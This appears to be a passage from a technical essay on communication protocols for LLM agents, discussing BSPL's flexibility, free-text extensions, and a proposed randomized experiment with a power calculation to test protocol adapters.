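A language model can interpret an unfamiliar message and ask about anything unclear, an ability that a fixed list of messages seems to give up. Some designers of agent standards instead let agents negotiate message formats while running. Sander, Gidey and colleagues (2026) found two such protocols among the nine they examined in *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols*. They doubt that any single protocol can at once handle every kind of message, run efficiently and be easy for any agent to adopt.

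In a message to a group that works on agent protocols at the web standards body W3C, Chopra (2025) argued that information protocols support "maximally flexible interactions between agents". The argument is based on BSPL's sending rule, under which an agent's ability to send a message depends on what it knows, not on the order of messages.

This answers the objection about order but not the one about vocabulary. If a buyer wants to ask whether the figs are organic, and Purchase has no message for questions, the buyer's adapter can't send the question. The designer can add two messages, one for a free-text question and one for a free-text answer. The models can then discuss anything, while the price and the acceptance stay in parameters that the adapter protects. But if the seller promises a discount in the free text, the two agents must again interpret each other without a protocol.

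Whether a BSPL protocol is "maximally flexible" also depends on its designer, who can make it as rigid as any diagram. In Sikaroudi's airline experiment, enforcement did not significantly reduce the model's task success, but the experiment covered only one agent and a small set of tasks.

### An experiment that would settle the question

The missing experiment would have outsiders write the agents and would measure failures in running systems. Developers would work in pairs, one writing Buyer and the other Seller, without seeing each other's code. A second task would use the warehouse, because some faults appear only when messages from two senders meet. Researchers would assign pairs at random to three conditions, all in Python:

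- a shared data format and a description in prose;
- the same, plus a verified BSPL protocol as a document, with hand-coded agents;
- the same protocol, with Kiko as the adapter.

If pairs in the second condition did as well as those in the third, the benefit would come from writing the rules down and would not require the adapter. Halfway through, the requirements would change for every pair, for example by allowing the seller to ship before the buyer accepts.

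The researchers would then run every system on the same simulated network, which would delay, reorder, repeat and drop messages. They would also pair agents from different conditions, as would happen in an open market. The main measure would be the share of purchases in which the two agents' records conflict, or which stall although both principals want to continue. Stalled purchases must be included because an adapter can turn a wrong message into a missing one, and a study that counted only wrong messages would credit the adapter with removing the error. Development time would include time spent learning BSPL.

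The study would have to be larger than ACRE's. Suppose 40% of hand-coding pairs produce a system with a serious fault. If the adapter cut this to 10%, about 32 pairs per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the adapter cut it only to 20%, the study would need about 82 pairs per condition. Researchers could run a cheaper first round by having language models write the agents, which would let them collect hundreds of programs. However, models may leave out different things than people do.
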